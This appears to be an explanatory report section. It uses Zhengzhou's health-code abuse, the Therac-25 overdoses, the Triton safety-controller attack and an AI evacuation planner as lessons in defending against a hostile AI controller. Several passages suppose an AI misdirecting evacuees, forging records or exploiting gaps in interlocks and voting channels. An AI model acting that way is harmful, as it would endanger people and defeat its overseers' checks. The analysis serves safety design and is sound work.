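Safe Step learned by trial and error on simulated fires, with a reward for routes that kept the dose low. In a real building it would use live sensor readings instead of a simulation. In *Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations*, Fang, Tam and colleagues (2025) compared it with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path. Safe Step's route reduced the dose by about 62 percent in one test case, and in another it found a usable route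 where Dijkstra's algorithm failed. It also found lower-dose routes from various starting points in a more complicated building.

These were tests of calculated routes, not trials with people in a burning building, and the 62 percent comes from a single case. The current version handles only one storey and doesn't model how people get in each other's way. NIST calls the research early and expects such technology to start appearing in five to ten years. It says wider use will depend on reliability tests and regulators' approval.

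### What a person could check

In NIST's main example, a little smoke has entered a hallway and the nearest exit still looks usable. Safe Step predicts that the exit will be dangerous by the time the person gets there, so it sends them to a more distant one. A hostile controller could give the same direction to lead someone into danger. In both cases, the person would see an exit that looks usable and a sign pointing away from it.

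| What the person needs to know | Whether they can check it from the hallway |
|---|---|
| There is a fire | Sometimes, from smoke, heat or smell |
| The nearest exit is blocked now | Yes, if they can see it or have time to walk there |
| The nearest exit will soon be dangerous | No, because this is a forecast |
| The other route is safe | Only the part they can see |
| The sign shows what the model recommended | No |

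A forecast is most useful when it contradicts what people can see, which is also when they are least able to check it. People who try the near exit first despite the forecast might not have time to reach the other one.

Two independent sources of information would make it harder for an AI to send people into a danger that already exists, although neither could confirm a forecast. Designers could wire a smoke detector at each exit directly to the sign above it, so that no software could mark a smoke-filled exit as safe. Staff at the exits could also report what they see by radio.

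Parkland also shows why a second screen may not be enough. Police there relied on school video they believed was live. About 27 minutes after the gunman had left the building, an officer broadcast that the gunman was moving from the third floor to the second. Nobody had tampered with the recording, but the officers had no quick way to tell that it was old.

### How obedience to alarms wears out

A false school fire alarm, like the alarm before a gas discharge, can make people leave without physical force because they have learned to go at once. In Massachusetts, the fire department visits every school at least four times a year to run drills. Only the person in charge knows about a drill in advance, and everyone has to leave the building. New pupils must learn the procedure within three days.

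Many of the safeguards against a hostile controller don't work when people have been trained to obey alarms. For example, a door that always opens from the inside doesn't protect people from a false alarm, because they walk out willingly.

That obedience weakens if there are too many false alarms. If only one alarm in 50 means a real fire, someone who ignores them all will be right 49 times out of 50, and each false alarm will seem to confirm that staying put is safe. In January 2000, a dormitory fire at Seton Hall University in New Jersey killed three students. Many residents had ignored the alarm at first because there had been so many false ones.

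A hostile AI's first false alarm would therefore move more people than later ones. Checking alarms before they sound helps preserve people's trust by sparing them needless evacuations. But people who rarely hear a false alarm have even less reason to doubt one, so an AI that could bypass the check would be able to move them more easily.

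## Health codes used to stop protesters in Zhengzhou

In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used the health codes on people's phones, which China had introduced to contain COVID-19, to restrict bank customers who wanted to protest about frozen savings. A school lockdown keeps everyone in a building behind locked doors, but the codes let officials restrict particular people while the same doors stayed open to everyone else. The case shows people using a protective system to make others give in, which didn't happen in the gas accidents or the Germanwings crash. It can't show what an AI would want to do, because people gave the orders and the software made no choice of its own.

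### How the codes worked

Chinese cities began issuing health codes in February 2020, mostly inside the payment app Alipay and the messaging app WeChat. All 31 provincial governments had adopted them within 39 days, and by December 2021 they had more than 900 million users (Zhang 2022, *Decoding China's COVID-19 Health Code Apps*). City, provincial and national systems often existed side by side (*Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*).

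A green code let its holder move freely. In Hangzhou, one of the first cities to use the system, a yellow code meant seven days of quarantine and a red one meant fourteen. Red was for people who had the virus or might have it.

Four kinds of data were meant to determine the colour: identity details, the user's own report of symptoms and contacts, places visited, and medical information such as test results. Hangzhou's system could also use phone location records and a national database of close contacts, and it had access to a provincial database of "key populations", a term the published specifications didn't define.

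Places such as railway stations and shops displayed a QR code at the entrance. Visitors scanned it with their phones, which logged the visit and brought up their health code for staff to check. AP's *Residents say China used health tracker for crowd control* (2022) reports that people needed a green code for public transport, offices, restaurants and malls. People with red codes also couldn't stay in hotels, except ones the authorities used for quarantine. The system relied mostly on people, such as guards and receptionists, to turn away anyone with the wrong colour.

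In Henan, the province whose capital is Zhengzhou, the police and health departments supplied most of the information about who should get a red code, according to a report cited in *Alleged misuse of health code stirs public concern online* (Cao, 2022). A big data bureau ran the technology, and the epidemic command centre applied the codes.

### What happened to the depositors

On 18 April 2022, four rural banks in Henan shut down their online services, and customers could no longer withdraw their money. China Digital Times reports that deposits of more than 39 billion yuan, or nearly $6 billion, were frozen. Many customers lived in other provinces and had opened their accounts through online platforms. They held a large protest in Zhengzhou on 23 May, and some planned to return on 13 June.

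A tech worker named Liu, who had about 6 million yuan in one of the banks, arrived from Beijing on the Sunday. Gan reports in *China's bank run victims planned to protest* that he had a negative test and a green code. When he scanned the QR code to leave Zhengzhou station, his health code turned red. Police escorted him to a quarantine hotel, where there were about 40 depositors by evening. The next afternoon, police and local officials put him on a train home. His code was still red, so they exempted him from the scans that would have kept him out of the station.

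After a woman named Ai reached her hotel, police asked why she had come. She told them she wanted to withdraw her money, and shortly afterwards she found that her code was red. A man's code turned red before he left home, according to South China Morning Post's *Fears of data abuse as Chinese health code turns red*. He travelled anyway, and police took him to a university library, where staff from the banking regulator tried to persuade him and about ten others to leave.

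AsiaNews' *Zhengzhou* cites Chinese media reports that protesters had to quarantine in hospital for 14 days, stay at a designated hotel, or leave immediately under police escort. On 14 June, as news of the red codes spread, some depositors found that their codes had turned green again.

### Who gave the order

Zhengzhou's commission for discipline inspection and supervision announced an investigation on 17 June and published its findings five days later. The table is based on China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*.

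| Person | Role | Part in the scheme | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of social governance at the epidemic command centre | Made the decision | Dismissed from Party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | His deputy | Made the decision | Serious Party warning and demotion |
| Chen Chong | Official responsible for managing health codes | Carried it out | Serious demerit |
| Zhao Yong | Official responsible for social stability | Carried it out | Demerit |
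| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of a local big data company | Carried it out | Demerit |

The commission counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a venue's QR code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone sent them, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* (2022).

The commission didn't explain how the officials had obtained the bank customers' details, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. Chen Zhi, a Shanghai lawyer, told the magazine that the penalties were internal Party discipline and that any legal liability would depend on further investigation. China Daily, however, reported that the penalties were also based on a law about disciplining public officials.

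### Red codes again in July

On 7 and 8 July, depositors in several provinces reported red codes again. In *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*, the Yicai reporter Feng Hao (2022) wrote that some saw a message that Henan rated their health risk as high. One depositor said that around 400 of them had planned to reach Zhengzhou on 8 July. The city's big data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an overnight upgrade and said it had fixed them by 8 a.m.

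Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) describes a woman in Shandong province who saw a red code at 6 a.m. and called Zhengzhou's hotline two hours later. Her code turned green within minutes. The timing is consistent with the bureau's explanation, but also with someone changing her code when she complained. The bureau didn't explain why a technical fault would affect depositors who had stayed in their own cities. The upgrade may have accidentally restored an old list of their names, which would mean that the list still existed after the officials were punished.

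Depositors demonstrated in Zhengzhou again on 10 July despite the red codes, and the authorities suppressed the protest after violent clashes. The next day, officials promised to start repaying customers with less than 50,000 yuan in the banks, according to Central Banking's *Chinese authorities step in amid banking crisis in Henan*.

### Why the red codes worked

The officials wanted the depositors to go home, and they had leverage because a red code cut a person off from transport, shops and ordinary hotels. AP mentions one man whose code turned green, which restored his freedom of movement, a few hours after police made him leave Zhengzhou.

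The restriction also looked like a health measure, so anyone who disputed a red code could seem willing to infect other people. A negative test didn't prove the code was wrong, because a recently infected person can still test negative. According to AsiaNews, some depositors took repeated tests and stayed red. The city hotline told a reporter that people with red codes could try to change them by following prevention rules such as getting tested. This was reasonable advice for someone with a genuine red code, but it couldn't help someone whose code had nothing to do with the virus.

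Officials could aim a red code at a named person, whereas a fire alarm or a locked door affects everyone nearby. Other travellers walked through the same station without noticing anything wrong. But the targeting wasn't perfect, and one depositor told Sixth Tone that the codes of four relatives registered in the same household had also turned red.

The people at the doors turned away everyone with a red code, so they didn't need to know the reason for it. Although Henan and Shandong had separate systems, a false rating in one province could restrict people in the other. A depositor in Shandong told Yicai that his Shandong code had turned red because of information from Henan.

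The police in Zhengzhou probably knew the reason. They had asked Ai why she was in the city, and they brought in the banking regulator's staff to talk to people who were supposedly a health risk. Liu was also allowed to board a train with a red code, which suggests nobody seriously thought he was infectious.

The depositors had no quick way to appeal. *Digital risk distribution and COVID-19* notes that the rules for assigning colours weren't public and that requests for corrections overloaded the support hotline. Sixth Tone also reported on a Zhengzhou resident with no apparent connection to the banks, whose code turned yellow after a train ride and stayed yellow despite repeated calls to the disease control office. Because genuine mistakes were also hard to correct, a depositor's failure to get an answer didn't by itself suggest that the code had been changed on purpose.

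### How the depositors exposed the scheme

The depositors found out by testing the system themselves. One of them shared a photo of a Zhengzhou QR code in a chat group. Qiu, a teacher in Jiangsu province who hadn't travelled to Henan to protest, scanned it and his code turned red. He then scanned it with his wife's phone, and her code stayed green. The hotline told him there was an error in the database.

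Other evidence suggested that the codes turned red because of the bank accounts. China Daily's *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud* reported that a depositor's code turned red after he or she flew in from Sichuan, while passengers who weren't depositors had no such trouble. Chang and Luo (2022) reported in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* that official data showed no COVID-19 risk areas anywhere in Henan at the time.

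The misuse of health codes in Zhengzhou was easier to detect because it affected many depositors, who had been in contact for weeks and could compare results. About two-thirds of the red codes in the commission's count belonged to people outside Zhengzhou who had scanned a shared code, some of them specifically to see what would happen. A single red code is harder to interpret. In November 2021, the human rights lawyer Xie Yang said his code had turned red on the morning of a flight to visit the mother of an imprisoned journalist. It may have been changed to stop him from going, but it could also have been a coincidence or a genuine warning.

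By 18 June, posts about the case on the social media site Weibo had more than 2.1 billion views. A former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times criticised the misuse of health codes, and so did an account run by the main Communist Party newspaper.

### What could have caught it sooner

The officials broke existing rules. National guidelines had prohibited misuse of the codes since January 2021, and a data protection law in force from that November required a clear purpose for using personal information. After the scandal, a health official repeated at a State Council (2022) press conference that nobody may assign or change codes for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. But these rules didn't physically prevent anyone from changing a code, and mainly gave investigators grounds to punish the officials afterwards.

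Shen and Wang (2023), in *Regulating China's health code system to prepare for future pandemics*, recommend a national law with public rules for changing codes and legal remedies for people given the wrong code. Public rules would have let depositors see that they didn't meet the conditions for a red code. The rules would help more if the phone also displayed the specific reason for the code's colour.

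Designers could also make the software reject a red code unless the entry cites a test result, an infected contact or a visit to a risk area. Officials could still invent a reason, but they would have to falsify more than a thousand records, and laboratories or the supposed contacts might contradict those records. Logging who made each change would make the culprits easier to identify. A sudden rise in red codes in a province with no risk areas could trigger an automatic review.

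Someone outside the command centre would have to read the log and conduct the review. Henan divided the work among several bodies, which might have provided a check, but officials from different parts of the system cooperated. China also has no independent data protection authority, according to Zhang's legal study.

On 28 June the National Health Commission opened an online complaints board for people facing excessive epidemic controls. By 7 July the provinces had sent it 13,862 reports on how they were handling complaints, and 11,609 of these cases were closed, according to Xinhua (2022). That is fairly fast for a national complaints system, but a person stuck at a station needs an answer within hours. A doctor independent of the command centre could check the recorded reason and restore the green code if there was none. Any appeal carries some risk of releasing an infected person, but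 this one would depend on the record, not on how persuasive the person was.

### If an AI assigned the codes

Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin needed three other people to carry out their decision, and any of the three could have refused or told a journalist. An AI that controlled the database could change the codes without help. It could also invent test results to justify the changes, so the laboratories would have to keep separate records that it couldn't edit. If it targeted only a few people at a time, they would, like Xie, have nobody to compare results with.

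The AI would still rely on people to enforce the codes. A guard can let someone with a red code through, as officials did for Liu. But in Zhengzhou the authorities decided when to make such exceptions, and they made them to send protesters home. To protect people from a hostile AI, staff would need permission to accept other evidence, such as a paper certificate from a doctor, and to know when to accept it.

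Public anger put pressure on officials in Zhengzhou who could lose their jobs, but an AI that controlled the codes might not care about a scandal. The public would then have to put pressure on people who could correct the codes without the AI or tell shops and stations to stop checking them.

China relaxed its COVID-19 controls at the end of 2022, and people no longer needed a green code to enter shops, use public transport or travel between cities. Some local governments kept their apps and added other services. Hainan province's app, for example, also gives access to buses in Haikou. Shen and Wang support such upgrades but want their use to be voluntary. If passengers can still buy an ordinary bus ticket, whoever controls the app can't keep them off the bus by changing a code.

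## The Therac-25 and the removal of hardware interlocks

A hardwired interlock on a dangerous machine can block a bad command no matter who or what gives it. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, relied less on such interlocks than the model before it. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result.

The Therac-25 was a radiation treatment machine, not a safety system, but it is relevant here because one computer both ran the treatment and did most of the safety checking. The overdoses were accidents on machines in clinical use and involved no AI or intent to harm. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records, but they could learn little about how the manufacturer had developed the software.

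### Two kinds of beam from one machine

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons to destroy tumours. It treated tissue near the surface with the electrons directly, and reached deeper tissue by firing them at a target to produce X-rays.

A rotating turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. In electron mode, this included magnets that spread the narrow beam to a safe concentration by sweeping it back and forth. In X-ray mode, it included the target and a cone-shaped flattener, which made the X-rays uniform but absorbed most of them. To get a useful dose through the flattener, the machine needed about 100 times as much beam current as in electron mode. That current could kill a patient if the beam came on without the target and flattener in place.

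The turntable had a third position, called field light, in which a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall. The beam was never supposed to be on in this position.

### What the Therac-20 had in hardware

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had built the earlier Therac-20 with a French partner, CGR. They based it on an older machine that clinics had used without a computer. They added a computer only for convenience and kept the older machine's safety hardware. Separate circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks enforced other conditions.

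AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and chose not to duplicate all of the hardware interlocks used in earlier machines. The computer both moved the turntable and checked its position, so a single software fault could cause both the control and the safeguard to fail.

One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing parts of the code from earlier Therac machines. AECL seems to have done little testing of the software separately from the rest of the machine. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying the figure.

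### The six overdoses

A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 200 rads. The table gives the estimates that Leveson and Turner report. They are uncertain, because clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different doses.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Injury | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Loss of a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
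| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; the patient died of cancer in November | Unknown, possibly the same fault as in January 1987 |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer that needed surgery | Unknown |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis, and death after five months | Timing fault during editing |
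| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Brain injury, and death after three weeks | Timing fault during editing |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Burns, and death in April; the patient already had terminal cancer | Skipped turntable check |

### A quick correction in Tyler

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler was preparing an electron treatment for a man's back. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". The other entries were right, so she pressed the return key several times to accept them. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

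The speed of her correction had exposed a timing fault:

1. The program stored the chosen mode in a piece of memory with two halves. One task used the first half to position the turntable, and another used the second half to set up the beam.
2. After the operator entered "x", the second task loaded the X-ray settings and began adjusting the magnets that steer the beam. This took about eight seconds.
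3. The program was supposed to watch for edits during that time. Because of a coding mistake, it looked for them only while it was setting the first magnet.
4. The operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up. The turntable task used the new entry, but the beam task kept the X-ray settings.
5. The program treated the data entry as complete because the cursor had already reached the bottom line once. It had no check that the turntable and the beam settings matched.

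The patient therefore received the strong X-ray current as a concentrated beam of electrons. He felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back.

The machine shut itself down after a moment, but it had already delivered the overdose. The console displayed "Malfunction 54", which was listed on a sheet on the machine only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this error meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed 6 of the 202 units of radiation the operator had requested. This reading was far too low because the beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose.

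The computer classified the problem as a "treatment pause", which let the operator continue by pressing one key. She pressed it as the patient was getting up to find help, and the beam hit him again. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door.

### Why one key could restart the beam

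The operator had good reason to think the pause was harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 malfunctions related to low dose rates on some days. One operator involved in an overdose testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

The danger of the one-key restart was already known. In Hamilton, the operator had tried the treatment five times because the display kept showing "no dose". In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make the machine require a complete reset after such malfunctions. AECL instead reduced the number of restarts allowed from five to three, but in Tyler a single restart injured the patient a second time.

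In a later article, *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) states the general design principle that a system should be easy to put into a safe state and hard to put into a dangerous one. The Therac-25 machine made it easy to turn the beam back on after an unexplained error.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and couldn't reproduce the error. One reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient, and the engineers suggested an electrical problem. The clinic put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, with the same result. She remembered exactly what she had typed, and the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, practised with her until they could bring up Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after he told them to type quickly.

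### The same fault in the Therac-20

After the second Tyler accident, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, checked whether the Therac-20 his centre used for teaching had the same problem. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week, and after a while the trouble stopped for months. Borger found that some of the students' unusual edits to the settings triggered the fault that had caused the Tyler overdoses. On the Therac-20, the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

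The Therac-20 and Therac-25 are good evidence that hardware can stop a software fault from killing someone. The same fault occurred in both machines, but it only blew fuses in the Therac-20, which had independent protective circuits. The Therac-25 lacked those circuits, and the fault produced a beam that AECL measured at 25,000 rads.

The comparison with the Therac-20 isn't a controlled experiment, though. The Therac-25 had a different accelerator design and a higher maximum energy, and different people had adapted the shared software. Nobody took the circuits out of a Therac-20, or added them to a Therac-25, and then repeated the same edits. The comparison also covers only one fault, so it doesn't establish that the Therac-20's hardware would have prevented the other four overdoses, three of which have no known cause.

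The interlocks also hid the fault. The Chicago machine had been blowing fuses since the centre acquired it, but nobody traced the problem to the software until patients had died on the Therac-25, in which AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's routines. Leveson and Turner argue that safety is a property of the whole system, so software that has run safely on one machine can be deadly on another.

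### The hardware that AECL added

In February 1987, after the second Yakima accident, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had AECL tell clinics to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. The FDA had concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe, and it demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL's final plan that July included the following hardware. The last column is inferred from how the devices work.

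| Addition | What it does | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pulse shutdown circuit | Stops the beam after one pulse above a fixed limit, without using the software | Pulses of normal strength that continue for too long |
| Turntable interlock | Blocks the beam in the field-light position or between positions | An X-ray-strength beam with the turntable in the electron position, as in Tyler |
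| Interlock with the bending magnet | Makes sure that the target and flattener are in place for X-rays | Errors in an ordinary electron treatment |
| Potentiometer on the turntable | Measures the turntable's position separately and shows it to the operator | Anything the operator doesn't notice |
| Foot switch | Lets certain parts move only while the operator holds it down | Errors in the beam itself |

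An independent consultant had recommended the potentiometer in September 1985, and the Canadian regulator had asked for an independent turntable interlock that November. AECL installed neither at the time. These devices might have prevented the 1987 Yakima overdose, but probably not the ones in Tyler, where the turntable was in a permitted position but the beam was wrong for that position.

Even the regulators' list was incomplete. A new safety analysis found hazards in four subsystems that the previous version of the plan hadn't covered. The analysis called for ten hardware changes, most importantly interlocks to back up the software's control of beam spreading and energy.

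### Software checks compared with hardware interlocks

Software interlocks have advantages. They can compare many conditions at once, such as the prescription, the turntable position and the magnet settings. Comparing the last two would have caught the Tyler fault. Software can also report what went wrong, whereas a blown fuse in Chicago didn't show which edit had caused it. Software doesn't wear out, and it can detect worn hardware. After the Hamilton accident, AECL found that one broken connection in the turntable's position switches could give the computer the wrong position. It changed the switch code to tolerate such a break and added a software check that the turntable was moving.

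The 1987 Yakima accident illustrates the main disadvantage of removing hardware interlocks, because the software had an interlock and it failed. The program checked the turntable only when a certain variable was not zero. The set-up routine ran several hundred times before a treatment and added one to the variable each time. The variable could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, with the turntable still in the field-light position, and the beam came on.

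Testing is unlikely to find every error that depends on such precise timing. Hardware also fails, but usually in fewer ways, so its failures are easier to protect against. Leveson and Turner advise keeping standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, and building protection into the software too. The two work well together because the hardware can stop the beam while the software reports the reason. In 2017 Leveson found that engineers still often replaced hardware safeguards with software. Where they kept the hardware, software often controlled it, so the safeguard wasn't independent.

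### Why fixing one bug wasn't enough

After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a switch, although it had never observed the switch fail. It modified the machines and told hospitals that its analysis showed safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". Three months later, a patient in Yakima developed striped burns. The hospital's staff ruled out an overdose partly because of AECL's claim, and they X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

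Leveson and Turner warn against blaming accidents on a particular software bug, since "there is always another software bug." They also blame poor software engineering, unrealistic risk estimates and AECL's failure to follow up reports. In 1985 the physicist in Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers told him that was impossible. The missing interlocks don't fully explain the accidents either, since a serious investigation in 1985 might have prevented the later deaths even without new hardware.

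### A software fault and a controller with aims

The Tyler fault harmed patients only when somebody corrected an entry within a few seconds. A hostile AI in control of the same machine could combine the X-ray current with the electron position whenever it chose, and display a low dose so that the operator pressed the key again. A hardwired interlock would stop both the fault and the AI, because it responds to the state of the machine, whatever the reason for the command.

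But interlocks cover only the conditions their designers foresaw. An AI that wanted to harm someone could search for a condition they missed, which a fault would reach only by chance. It might leave a beam of normal strength on for too long, or give too little radiation to cure the cancer. Interlocks are especially poor at preventing undertreatment, because they can turn a beam off but can't make the computer deliver one.

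AECL's later safety analysis shows how designers can overlook the need for a hardware interlock when they consider only faults. A consultant inspected the code that turned off the beam and found no way for it to go wrong, so the analysis called for no additional hardware interlock there. Leveson and Turner doubted that anyone could be so sure about software this complex. Even if the consultant was right, the finding applied only to the program as written and would give no assurance if an AI could rewrite the program or send its own commands.

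A separate dose counter, wired to cut off the beam without the computer, would protect against a treatment that ran too long. The machine's users had asked AECL for a fixed chamber to monitor the dose and the pulses. A clinic in Halifax had already installed one itself, and Yakima was getting one, but AECL left it optional for everyone else.

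## The Triton attack on a plant's safety controllers

In 2017, attackers took control of safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Unlike the Therac-25, such a plant has a separate safety instrumented system to shut it down in an emergency, and the attackers targeted that system. The attack is known as Triton, after the malware investigators found. The attackers were people, not an AI, and the equipment was live. They apparently wanted to keep the system from protecting the plant, and the usual reliability calculations for such systems leave out that danger.

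### A sensor, a logic unit and a valve

Suppose a vessel should hold gas at about 10 bar (all the pressures here are invented). The plant's operational control system reads a pressure sensor and constantly adjusts an inlet valve to keep the gas at that pressure. The safety instrumented system has its own sensor and logic unit, and its own shut-off valve on the same pipe as the inlet valve. The logic unit closes the shut-off valve if the sensor reads above a fixed limit, say 14 bar.

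The protections act in sequence. A training slide by Honeywell (2017), which makes industrial controls, shows a process value rising past three levels. At the first, an alarm sounds and an operator should act. The second triggers an automatic shutdown, and the third triggers a mechanical one. In the imaginary vessel, the alarm could sound at 12 bar, the shut-off valve close at 14, and a spring-loaded relief valve open at 16.

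The Saudi plant's safety devices stop the process without anyone's approval as soon as enough of them indicate that it is unsafe. E&E News, an energy news service, compares them to a household circuit breaker.

The shut-off valve may stay open for years before it needs to close. During that time, a stuck valve or a logic unit programmed to ignore high pressure can go unnoticed, as a disabled alarm can.

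### The shutdowns that exposed the attack

E&E News identified the plant in 2019 as Petro Rabigh, a large refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea. But *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) says nobody has confidently identified the company.

According to E&E News, a safety controller shut down part of the plant on a Saturday in June 2017, although everything seemed to be working normally. Specialists from Schneider Electric, the controller's manufacturer, tested it on site and then in their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

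At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant again. The engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators searched further and found the malware, which had compromised at least six safety controllers. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the automatic shutdown, which exposed the attackers, to bugs in their malware that several controllers detected as an anomaly. The shutdown was therefore a wrongful actuation. The label "safe failure" fits fairly well, since the owner lost production but the attack caused no physical damage.

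The June shutdown was a warning, but the specialists treated it as a malfunction, much as AECL's engineers had done in Tyler. Their mistake is understandable because broken equipment also causes unexplained shutdowns, presumably far more often than attackers do. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to consider whether an attack caused such faults.

### Whom governments blamed

In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian government research institute, over its connection to Triton, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware That Targets Industrial Systems* (2020) reports. The security company FireEye had linked the institute to the attack two years earlier.

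On 24 March 2022, US prosecutors unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* notes that an indictment is only an allegation. Britain imposed its own sanctions the same day. The *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2022) from OFSI, which implements British financial sanctions, holds the institute responsible.

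The motive is less certain. Relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, and some observers told E&E News that the plant might have been a convenient place to practise before an attack elsewhere.

### Why investigators feared a missing shutdown

*What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (2018), a Chemical Processing article by two industry analysts, argues that someone who attacks a safety system wants either to shut the plant down or to stop it from shutting down safely. The second aim better explains the extra trouble of reaching the safety system, because an attacker can shut a plant down more easily through its ordinary control system.

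The Department of Justice alleges that the attackers designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. OFSI cites evidence that the shutdown was inadvertent and that the institute was trying to cause "a highly dangerous physical consequence", possibly an explosion. Julian Gutmanis, who, according to E&E News, led the first outside investigation, feared explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide.

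A disabled safety system hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. An attacker could wait for an ordinary malfunction, but investigators believed the Triton attacker had also breached the plant's control system. Someone who controls both systems can cause an emergency and keep the safety system from responding to it.

The attackers made no demands, so this wasn't coercion. E&E News's sources thought the attackers had meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment to strike. Such access could give a government leverage in a later conflict, but only while it remained secret or the victim couldn't remove it. An owner that learned of the threat could close the plant and rebuild the controllers, as Petro Rabigh eventually did with outside help.

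The attackers were in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system, according to Jeffries and colleagues. An AI might start from a stronger position, because if engineers had authorised it to maintain both systems, it would already have the access the attackers worked to get.

### How likely three channels are to fail

Engineers judge a safety system by the probability that it will fail when it is needed. The calculation below uses invented but plausible numbers. Each "channel" is one complete path that can detect high pressure and signal for a shutdown.

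Suppose a channel has λ = 2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours, meaning faults that would stop it from acting and that nobody notices until a test or an emergency. Technicians test it once a year, so T = 8,760 hours.

At time *t* after a test, the probability that the channel has failed is about λt. It rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. An emergency could come at any time in the year, so the average is what matters:

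λT/2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

The channel would fail in about one emergency in 114.

Now suppose the system has three such channels and shuts the plant down when any two of them signal for it. One broken channel can neither block a needed shutdown nor cause a false one. The system fails to act only if at least two channels have failed. There are three pairs, and the probability that both channels in a given pair have failed is about (λt)². Averaged over the year, this is (λT)²/3 for each pair, or (λT)² for all three, which is about 0.0003.

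This figure assumes that the channels fail separately. In practice, the same bad batch of parts, blocked pipe or careless technician can disable all of them. Engineers allow for such common-cause failures with a fraction β, the share of failures that affect every channel at once. With β at 5 percent, the probability is

((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2 ≈ 0.00028 + 0.00044 ≈ 0.0007

or about one emergency in 1,400. Voting has made the system about twelve times more reliable than a single channel, and common causes now account for about three-fifths of the remaining risk.

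This simplifies the formula in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of slides from an industry group that promotes the IEC 61508 family of standards. The simplified version leaves out repair time and the faults that equipment detects in itself. The slides also multiply β by 1.5 for two-out-of-three voting, which would raise the result to about 0.0009.

Real systems often do worse than the simple formula suggests. The association's example system has three pressure sensors, two processors and two shut-off valves, and it fails in about one emergency in 777. The failure rate rises to one in 295 when the calculation includes the higher β and allows for tests that miss some faults.

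### What the arithmetic leaves out

Voting among the three channels works because a fault in one usually leaves the other two working. A party that controlled only one channel could fail to block a shutdown, since the other two would outvote it, but if it can command all three, it can tell them all not to act.

Let *q* be the probability that whoever is in command would withhold the shutdown in a real emergency, and *p* the probability that the equipment fails by itself. The total probability of failure is q + (1 − q)p. The table applies this formula to the two systems above.

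| Chance that the party withholds the shutdown | One channel fails to act | Two-out-of-three system fails to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0088 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1% | 0.0098 | 0.0017 |
| 1% | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 0.108 | 0.101 |

With an honest controller, the voting system is twelve times better. With a 1 percent chance of betrayal, it is less than twice as good, and at 10 percent the difference is hardly worth paying for. Adding a fourth or fifth channel under the same command wouldn't help, because *q* would stay the same.

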